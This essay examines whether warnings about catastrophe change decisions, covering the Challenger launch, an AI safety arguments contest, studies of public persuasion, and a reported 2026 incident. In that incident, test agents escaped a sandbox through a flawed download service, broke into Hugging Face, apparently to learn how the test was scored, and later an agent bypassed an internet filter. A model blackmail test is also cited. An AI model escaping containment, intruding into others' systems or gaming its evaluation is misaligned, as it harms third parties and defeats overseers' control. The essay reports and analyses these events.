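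Any graph would also probably have been less decisive than Tufte thought. Thiokol had briefed NASA headquarters on the seals in August 1985, and the Commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. NASA kept flying while engineers worked on a new design, because waiting for it would have grounded the shuttle for about two years. Several officials told the Commission that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the engineers' objections. They may have been right, but they said so after seven people had died, when hardly anyone would have said otherwise.

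### Who had to prove what

Before earlier launches, Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that the boosters were ready to fly. Lund testified that on this evening his staff instead found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

Nobody could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals hadn't failed even on the day of the accident. An engineer who claimed to have proved that all the seals would fail would have been wrong.

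NASA could have justified a delay without such proof. Waiting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than D, where p is the chance of losing the shuttle that the cold adds, L is the cost of losing it and D is the cost of waiting. Suppose a day's delay cost $1 million and the shuttle was worth $3 billion, without counting the crew. NASA should then have waited if the cold added more than 1 in 3,000 to the chance of a disaster. Boisjoly couldn't give a figure for p, but his evidence made it hard to argue that p was that small.

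Past success had also made the managers too confident. After 24 successful flights, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. But if every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96²⁴). Feynman called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", because each time the shuttle came back with worn rings, people took its return as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

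The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Hardy's remark had made much difference to him. Whatever his reasons, Thiokol's managers could withdraw the engineers' objection, and Hardy had already said he wouldn't launch without Thiokol's agreement.

Thiokol's engineers at first recommended staying within the conditions they had experience of, and AI engineers could do the same. A team that has tested an agent only on copies of a database can object to connecting it to the live one, and doesn't need to estimate the chance of a disaster. The rule is useful only if the company has agreed to it before a launch date is at stake.

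### A prize for short arguments

Thiokol's engineers had more than a dozen charts and an audience of specialists, but they still failed to stop the Challenger launch. The AI Safety Arguments Competition of 2022 sought much shorter warnings, offering $20,000 in prizes for paragraphs and single sentences that would convince technology executives, policymakers or machine-learning researchers that AI risk is real and important. The organisers planned to test the entries on each audience and publish the best in a collection anyone could use. They wanted sound arguments that didn't promote a particular technical solution.

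The announcement started a dispute among people already worried about AI. One critic complained that the prizes rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true. He also disliked that the competition asked for one-liners and offered no prize for arguments that the risk is small, but he conceded that it might be worth holding. A defender replied that careful reasoning had so far failed to persuade the people who mattered, that ordinary persuasion has a much better record, and that avoiding a catastrophe may depend on politics.

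The critic's worry holds even if most entrants are honest. Suppose 60 of 100 entries are accurate and 40 are misleading. Misleading entries can leave out awkward qualifications, so suppose 30% of them are striking, compared with 10% of the accurate ones. A judge who picks the striking entries will choose 12 misleading ones and 6 accurate ones. Judges can avoid this by checking entries for accuracy first, then choosing the most persuasive of those that pass. The organisers' request for soundness suggests they wanted something like this.

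The lack of a prize for opposing arguments seems less serious when the audience is executives, who hear plenty of arguments for building AI quickly. It matters more for policymakers, who may use the collection to decide how worried to be. The limit on length is harder to defend, because an executive who gets one sentence about AI usually lacks the background to understand it. The sentence "The rings have never flown below 53°F" could have stopped the Challenger launch, but only because the people on the call already knew what the rings did.

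### What happened between July and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The AI agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from the internet. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* describes how the agents escaped through a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, might hold material related to the test, and broke into its systems.

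The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. In its August report on the agents' behaviour, METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Over the next two months, the companies and their employees responded:

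- **End of July:** staff at the leading companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier".
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until 28 August.
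- **26 August:** OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their reports on the attack.
- **31 August:** Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and had paused some riskier training for several weeks.
- **Second week of September:** Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports.
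- **12 September:** Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress.
- **15 September:** Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.
- **By 25 September:** OpenAI paused all other training and use of its most capable models with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
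- **28 September:** the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits that its operators set.
- **29 September:** Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

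Amodei gave two reasons for his essay: the attack on Hugging Face, and AI's much faster progress since the summer, which he attributed largely to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) sets out his three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, check that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Leading companies would be allowed to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could find ways to verify it.

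Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for a slower pace and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Homeland Security Newswire) that Google's leadership also agreed within 24 hours.

### What moved the companies?

Coxon's public warning and Amodei's essay both came too late to cause the pauses in August. Beyond that, the order of these events can't show what caused them.

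Incidents are the most likely cause of those pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its training within about a month of discovering that its agents had escaped. The pause in September also followed an incident, though reports differ on which. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said that an agent had got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer. Because reports disagree about which incident led to the pause, outsiders can't be confident about how much incidents mattered compared with other factors.

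Arguments alone had not been enough. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and their companies kept racing. But the arguments may have changed how the companies understood the attack. A manager who didn't know the argument that an AI system might pursue the wrong goal could have treated the attack as an ordinary security problem, repaired the download service and carried on. Someone who knew the argument had a reason to examine the training as well. Arguments and incidents may therefore have worked together, with the arguments having little effect until an incident fitted them.

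Staff can put pressure on an AI company because it depends on a small number of people whom its rivals would like to hire. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He had signed the employees' letter himself, though, so it's hard to tell whether he was following his staff or leading them. But a letter from staff doesn't always persuade a chief executive. Meta's employees signed it too, and Zuckerberg still saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

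The evidence on liability is weaker, and it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits caused a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has to tell investors about serious risks. That duty might make its leaders more careful about the risks themselves, or only about what they put in writing. Business Today reports that some investors sold technology shares after the calls for a slowdown, so the warnings may have cost the industry money.

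Competition seems to have both hindered and encouraged action on warnings. Fear of falling behind is the usual reason for not slowing down, and two of Amodei's three proposals are meant to reduce that fear, one between companies and the other between countries. But Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators within a day. Once one company makes a popular commitment, its rivals look worse if they don't match it. Altman's response doesn't show that Amodei persuaded OpenAI to worry, because *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's wish for restraint three days before Amodei's essay appeared.

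The Challenger inquiry could establish who knew what, and when, because it took testimony from the people involved and had their charts and faxes. For the decisions of 2026, outsiders have mostly company statements and press reports. An investigator would need internal messages from before and after each event to separate the causes. If OpenAI's managers were already planning a pause on 10 July, the attack didn't cause it. If they had refused a pause in June and ordered one in August for reasons they wrote down at the time, the case that the attack caused it would be much stronger.

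### Do the warnings serve the companies that give them?

French finance minister Roland Lescure made this charge most directly on 16 September. He said that the leading companies would keep their lead if everyone behind them slowed down, and that he could "clearly see their self-interest", according to CNA's *Calls to slow AI benefit US sector leaders, says French finance minister*. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, made a similar accusation in June. In franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he calls his American competitors' warnings "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation to stop others from catching up.

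The Irish Times lists other possible motives. The executives may want relief from an expensive race, or a cartel that regulators support. They may hope to head off stricter rules from outside, or to look important to national security. These suspicions are reasonable, but some conflict. A company that wants strict regulation to keep out small rivals would behave differently from one that makes voluntary promises to avoid regulation. A critic who accepts both explanations can attribute whatever the company does to self-interest.

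A speaker's motive also doesn't prove that a warning is false. Thiokol's engineers would have been just as right about the O-rings if they had hoped for a promotion. But a motive does reduce how much a listener should rely on the speaker's word, and that includes the critics' word. Mensch competes with the companies he accuses. Lescure was speaking at an event organised by a French start-up lobby, and wants France and Europe to speed up. Jensen Huang says a slowdown won't happen, but one would leave his company, Nvidia, with unsold chips.

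The strength of Lescure's objection depends on whom a proposal would restrict. It is strongest against leading companies agreeing on limits together, because such limits could prevent competitors from overtaking them. It is much weaker against letting outside evaluators into Anthropic, which exposes Anthropic's faults and does not restrict Mistral.

Expensive actions are also better evidence of belief than statements. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes his own warning. If 80% of executives who believed it would say so in public, and 60% of those who didn't would say the same, hearing him say it should raise her estimate to only 57%. If 30% of the believers would order an expensive pause, but only 5% of the others would, seeing him order one should raise her estimate from 50% to 86%. These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever an insincere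 executive would find a pause much harder to justify than a speech.

By this test, OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than its support for Amodei's essay. A company that stops its own training while its rivals continue gives up time and revenue, the opposite of what Lescure describes. But the pauses are evidence of a narrower belief than the warnings express. Any sensible company would stop a test that had just led to a break-in at another firm, whether or not its leaders thought AI could kill everyone. Two weeks is also a short time. Shelving a finished model is probably a bigger sacrifice, though an outsider can't easily tell whether the company also had commercial reasons.

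Critics can apply the same test to the companies' behaviour the rest of the time. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the executives describe a possible catastrophe while trying to win the race towards it. This may be hypocrisy, but a sincere executive could also race if he thinks that his rivals will build the same systems anyway and take less care. Racing is therefore weak evidence that he doesn't believe the warning, and better evidence that the warning won't restrain him until something also restrains his rivals.

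Even a sincere executive can be wrong. NDTV's *How AI Went From Hallucianating To Threatening Humanity* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. If he gave up a fortune to say so, listeners could be more confident that he meant it, but not that the figure was right. To judge the figure, they would need the evidence behind it, such as test results and records of what the AI agents did.

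Embedded evaluators could supply some of this evidence and check whether a company that announced a pause had really stopped. Their ability to change a decision would depend on their authority. On the evening of 27 January 1986, the Thiokol engineers' recommendation was enough to stop a launch until their own managers withdrew it. Evaluators would have more influence if a company needed their agreement to release a model and its managers couldn't give that agreement for them.

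## Do warnings of catastrophe change what the public believes and does?

Thiokol's engineers only had to persuade a few managers. Someone who warns the public about AI has a harder task, because members of the public can influence a company only indirectly, mostly through politics. A warning has to change what they believe and then lead them to act. Researchers have tested the first step several times but know much less about the second.

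### Seven pages about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether people think differently about AI after reading about it in human terms. They paid Americans without a computing background to answer questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. A short quiz followed each article. They analysed the answers of 815 people, all of whom got at least seven of the nine quiz questions right.

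Four groups each read a neutral explanation of either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest products and videos, written either with or without human terms. For example, one group read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and another that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence against any real effect on 12 of their 13 measures, which ranged from who is to blame for AI's mistakes to whether AI will replace teachers. The result for the other measure was inconclusive. Like the later crime experiments, this suggests that communicators can't expect much from changing their vocabulary.

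The fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophe: an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Afterwards they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points.

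Hou and colleagues assessed these changes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = p(data | H₁) / p(data | H₀)

H₀ is the hypothesis that the average answer didn't really change, and H₁ is the hypothesis that it did. For these questions, the researchers expected any change under H₁ to be less than half a point about two-thirds of the time. A factor of 10 means the results were ten times as likely under H₁ as under H₀. Hou and colleagues count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence for a change, one above 10 as strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

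For confidence in safety testing, the Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 37. Someone who had thought a change and no change equally likely should now put the chance of a change at 37/38, or 97%. A sceptic who had given it a 10% chance should multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by 37, which gives about 4 to 1, or 80%. For AI's effect on society, the factor was 147,324 even though the change was less than half a point, because a Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change and not the size of the change.

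The test compared the same people before and after reading, and people may answer differently the second time for other reasons, so it can't by itself establish that the articles caused the change. But Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to the five groups, so the other four are a rough control. On average, those four groups became 0.10 points more positive about AI's effect on society and 0.18 points more confident in safety testing. Relative to them, the catastrophe readers moved about half a point on both questions, which is good evidence that the articles were responsible.

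The result on loss of control was inconclusive (a factor of 0.68), even though the articles described AI systems that seek power. Readers' agreement with statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points, probably because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after people read the articles. For example, an earlier statement made the easily accepted claim that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while a later one said that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced systems off.

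Agreement fell in every group, including by about 0.35 points among people who read neutral articles about language models. Compared with the neutral articles, the catastrophe articles may therefore have raised concern about losing control by about 0.2 points. If answers varied about as much in the other groups, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.4 points.

People who read about catastrophe didn't become more inclined to hold developers responsible when AI causes harm. That matters to a campaign for regulating developers, because someone can come to dislike a technology without concluding that its makers should be held responsible for it. But the questions were about cases like a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong information, and people might judge a catastrophe differently.

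Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether these readers ended up with a more accurate view of AI. One question in the quiz asked whether the blackmail had happened in an artificial test or in real use, but the researchers used the quiz to exclude careless readers and didn't give it to people who hadn't read the articles.

### An evening at Harvard

A roughly hour-long event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 raised its audience's median estimate of existential risk from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89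 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

The jump in the median makes the effect look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* counts each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could move only in steps. It moved by one. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one after the event, and 6 chose a lower one.

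People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why newcomers moved further. The fall among the self-described experts is based on only two people and could easily be due to chance.

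There are several reasons not to expect the same effect elsewhere. People who attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* aren't typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50%, ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023, though people answering the Harvard survey had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. There was no control group, so we don't know how a similar audience would have reacted to an hour-long talk by a sceptic. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard.

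Soares wasn't a neutral observer either, since he co-wrote both the book and the study. His co-author on the study, Kestin, was the moderator. An independent team might have designed the survey differently, for example by contacting respondents again a month later, but these ties aren't a reason to doubt the counts.

The audience's confidence in its estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The largest rise, 0.80, was among those who had known only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares think this is evidence that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. It probably is, but a good speaker with a bad argument would also leave newcomers more worried and more confident.

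### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics fear that these warnings work too well. *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They randomly assigned some people to see five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

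Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about present harms. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

One result did support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051) after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they ran. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four on average would pass the usual 5% test by chance. They found no significant effect when they repeated the measurement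 in the third experiment, which had more participants.

This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms, but it answers only part of the objection. A survey respondent can rate extinction and biased software both eight out of ten, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time. Testing whether extinction warnings divert that kind of attention would mean studying editors and legislators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes appropriately claims only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically reduce attention to present problems.

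### From worry to support for regulation

People who campaign for regulation need the public to do more than worry. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a framing experiment, which varies the aspects of an issue that a message emphasizes. Among Americans who read no message about AI, 58% supported its development. Support was 55% among those who read one sentence warning that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect.

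Longer messages seem to have larger effects. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment from May 2024 in which Americans read invented news articles of about 400 words. One article warned about AI's effects on jobs, health care, public safety and education, and another described its benefits in the same areas. On a seven-point scale, the warning made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative than those of a control group, while the favourable article made them 0.40 points more positive. The warning also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points.

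The comparison with the control group isn't quite fair. The researchers dropped people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient members stayed in. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the article groups with 829 and 877. However, the 30-second cutoff applied to both article groups, and they still ended up 1.2 points apart, so the articles themselves probably had a real effect.

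The warning raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of its effect on people's expectations. Most people may already have wanted regulation, leaving little room for support to rise, or some may have come to fear AI without trusting the government to control it. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) also found that negative messages about AI's effect on the environment raised support for regulation, while positive messages lowered it. The source of the message made little difference.

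Both experiments used warnings about fairly ordinary harms, so they can't show how a warning about extinction would affect support for regulation. Supporting regulation in a survey also takes almost no effort, and people who do so may never write to a politician, or may choose a candidate for other reasons.

### Fear and a way out

Health researchers have studied since at least the 1950s what people do after a frightening message. They call such a message a fear appeal if it describes a threat in order to change what its audience thinks or does. One of the most widely used theories is the extended parallel process model, which *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* and *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* both describe. It works roughly like this:

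1. The reader judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she stops paying attention.
2. If the threat frightens her, she considers the response that the message recommends. She asks herself whether it would work and whether she could do it.
3. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she acts to reduce the danger. The model calls this danger control.
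4. If she sees no response that would work, she tries to reduce her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny the threat or get angry with whoever warned her. The model calls this fear control.

According to this model, a warning that AI could kill everyone is incomplete unless it also gives people something to do that they believe will help. An engineer who hears that her agent could wipe a database can restrict its access that afternoon, and a parent who hears that chatbots can harm vulnerable teenagers can talk to her son. If the same parent hears that AI may end humanity, she can write to her representative, but she may reasonably doubt that one letter will make much difference. A campaigner could make the letter seem more worthwhile by naming a bill, the date of the vote and the number of other people who have written.

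Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, most of them about health. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, so a typical person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the threat. Fear appeals seem to work better when they recommend a single action, such as getting a vaccination, than when they ask people to keep doing something for a long time, as *Misinformation lingers in memory* also reports.

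Researchers still disagree about how far to trust such results. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back several decades and notes that American institutions are also divided. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work. Some opponents argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and succeed only in very rare cases.

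A frightening message can also strengthen a false belief, even when it accurately describes a real danger. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, who showed people pictures of sick children to make the risks of not vaccinating more vivid. The pictures strengthened the mistaken belief that vaccines cause autism.

There is little evidence about whether warnings change what people do, even for vaccination. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

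Vaccination is also a much easier case than AI. A vaccine works, takes a few minutes and protects the person who gets it. Nobody can protect themselves alone from a worldwide loss of control of AI, and experts disagree about which laws would help. Warnings about AI will therefore probably move fewer people to act than the average effect in health research suggests.

### Eighteen messages about AI

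Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to studying action by asking 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

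Researchers call this method best-worst scaling, or maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people see the same four messages:

| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
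|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 400 | 150 | (400 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = +0.25 |
| Children | 300 | 200 | (300 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = +0.10 |
| Weapons | 200 | 250 | (200 − 250) ÷ 1,000 = −0.05 |
| Extinction | 100 | 400 | (100 − 400) ÷ 1,000 = −0.30 |

This method usefully stops people from calling every message excellent, but it can only rank the messages against each other. The scores in the table would add up to zero whether people found all four messages gripping or all four dull.

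For example, suppose 60% of people in one town would sign a petition after reading the message about jobs, and 50% after reading the one about extinction. In another town, the figures are 3% and 1%. If people in both towns rank the messages the same way, the messages will get the same scores in both. A campaigner who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the extinction message would get half the town to sign or almost nobody.

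The scores don't measure accuracy either, since an exaggerated claim that AI will soon take every office job might well score higher than a careful estimate of how many jobs are at risk. To measure action, Trippenbach and colleagues would have had to show each group a single message, show a control group none, and count how many people in each group signed a real petition.

The themes of jobs and children still did best when people had to choose. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last of the six themes overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

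Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one can change the result. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better writing might also improve the results for existential risk, but probably not enough to bring it to the top, because that theme did badly in so many groups.

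The messages about jobs succeeded, but they may not lead to much political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. In terms of the extended parallel process model, retraining was a response these people believed in, but the campaigners wanted political action.

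Trippenbach and colleagues hope that demands for action on jobs and children will produce broader rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They acknowledge that a campaign could instead end with something like age restrictions on chatbots. These might protect some children but would do nothing about an agent that escapes from a test. Campaigners who mainly want to prevent a catastrophe would therefore eventually have to justify the broader rules with an argument about catastrophe.

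### Do people avoid reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain existential risk's weak results partly with terror management theory. The theory holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. The researchers suggest that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with warnings about extinction, but say they are extending the theory from other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

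The studies of belief don't support the strong claim that most people dismiss reminders of death. Hou and colleagues' 97 readers became more negative about AI after reading several pages about catastrophe. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk raised concern about it. At Harvard, nine of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. If the claim were true, researchers would expect no change in these groups, or a change in the opposite direction.

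People may still avoid such warnings before they read them or forget them afterwards. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to frightening messages that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People may stop paying attention, turn against the person giving the warning, or try to escape it by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat. Hou and colleagues would have missed most inattention, because they paid people to read and excluded those who did badly on the quiz. The Harvard audience had chosen to come, so it probably left out people who avoid such warnings. Neither study checked what people remembered weeks later.

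The idea that people avoid the subject of death also doesn't explain the ranking of messages very well. Messages about children did very well in the test, even though people who talked about children in the focus groups repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk, though both concern death on a large scale.

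Internet searches show the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare up to September 2025, apart from small peaks such as the one after the 2023 statement on extinction. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. People looked for information about the death rather than avoiding the subject. A search takes little effort and may only mean that someone saw a headline, but people made these searches without a researcher asking them to.

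Trippenbach and colleagues offer two other explanations that fit these results better. One is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Most parents can imagine losing a child, but few people can picture a worldwide loss of control. The other is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every six months, it will be 16 times as long after two years (four doublings). Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount as in the first six months would guess only five times as long. To that person, a warning about much more capable systems may sound like science fiction.

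Based on the extended parallel process model, another possible explanation is that people ranked existential risk last because they couldn't see what to do about it. In that case, campaigners should keep the warning and add a realistic action, whereas if the mention of death puts people off, they should leave it out. Researchers could compare these explanations by giving some people a warning about extinction alone and others the same warning with a specific bill to support, then counting how many in each group write to their representative.

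### What opinion polls can add

An experiment can isolate the effect of a message, but it can't show whether years of warnings have changed public opinion. Polls can at least show whether opinion has moved. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI. The results were similar to those of its 2022 survey, despite the statement on extinction and a great deal of alarming news coverage in between. This suggests that the warnings hadn't greatly changed public opinion by then, though they may have kept it from becoming more favourable as people found uses for chatbots.

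Trippenbach and colleagues add that in various polls about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But when people in five countries ranked AI among other problems in June 2025, they put it below war, climate change and unemployment. People can sincerely tell a pollster they are worried about AI and still hardly think about it otherwise. The ranking probably matters more than the 60% to a politician deciding what to spend time on.

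All these polls and experiments came before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 and the executives' warnings that September. To find out whether those events changed opinion, a pollster would need to repeat questions from an earlier survey word for word. Even if worry had risen, she couldn't easily tell how much of the rise came from the attack, the warnings or something else, such as news about jobs. She would learn more by reinterviewing the same people, asking what they had heard since, and testing whether they could describe what the AI agents had done.

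## When do vivid demonstrations and stories mislead?

Most people know about dangerous AI behaviour from a handful of striking stories. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, most participants thought that letters such as K appear more often at the start of English words than in third place. These letters are actually more common in third place, but it's much easier to think of words by their first letter.

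The heuristic often works because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. People tended to overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder, and to underestimate deaths from asthma and diabetes, which rarely make the news.

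A story about an AI agent that blackmails an executive is memorable for much the same reasons a tornado is. Hardly anyone retells a story about an agent that gets a few invoices wrong, though such errors may be far more common.

### From a test to ordinary use

One case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. If a vendor promises that its agent will never delete a company's backups, a single deletion proves the vendor wrong. But one case can't show how often deletions happen, because that also depends on how many times the agent could have deleted the backups and didn't.

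Suppose researchers design a test to make an agent delete backups, and it does so in 90 of 100 runs. The true rate in that test is probably between 83% and 94%. The number of deletions to expect in ordinary use is

N × (q × r + (1 − q) × s)

where N is the number of tasks, q is the share of tasks that resemble the test, r is how often the agent deletes backups in those tasks, and s is how often it does so in all the others. The test gives an estimate of r, but no information about q or s. If the agent handles a million tasks a month, r is 90% and s is zero, the results are:

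| Share of tasks that resemble the test | Deletions a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 |

The test result fits all three rows equally well. Another 10,000 runs would make the 90% figure more precise but wouldn't help the researchers tell which row is right. The rate may also differ in real use, because an agent at work usually has more options than one in a test. If it took a harmless option 95% of the time, the 900 deletions would fall to 50.

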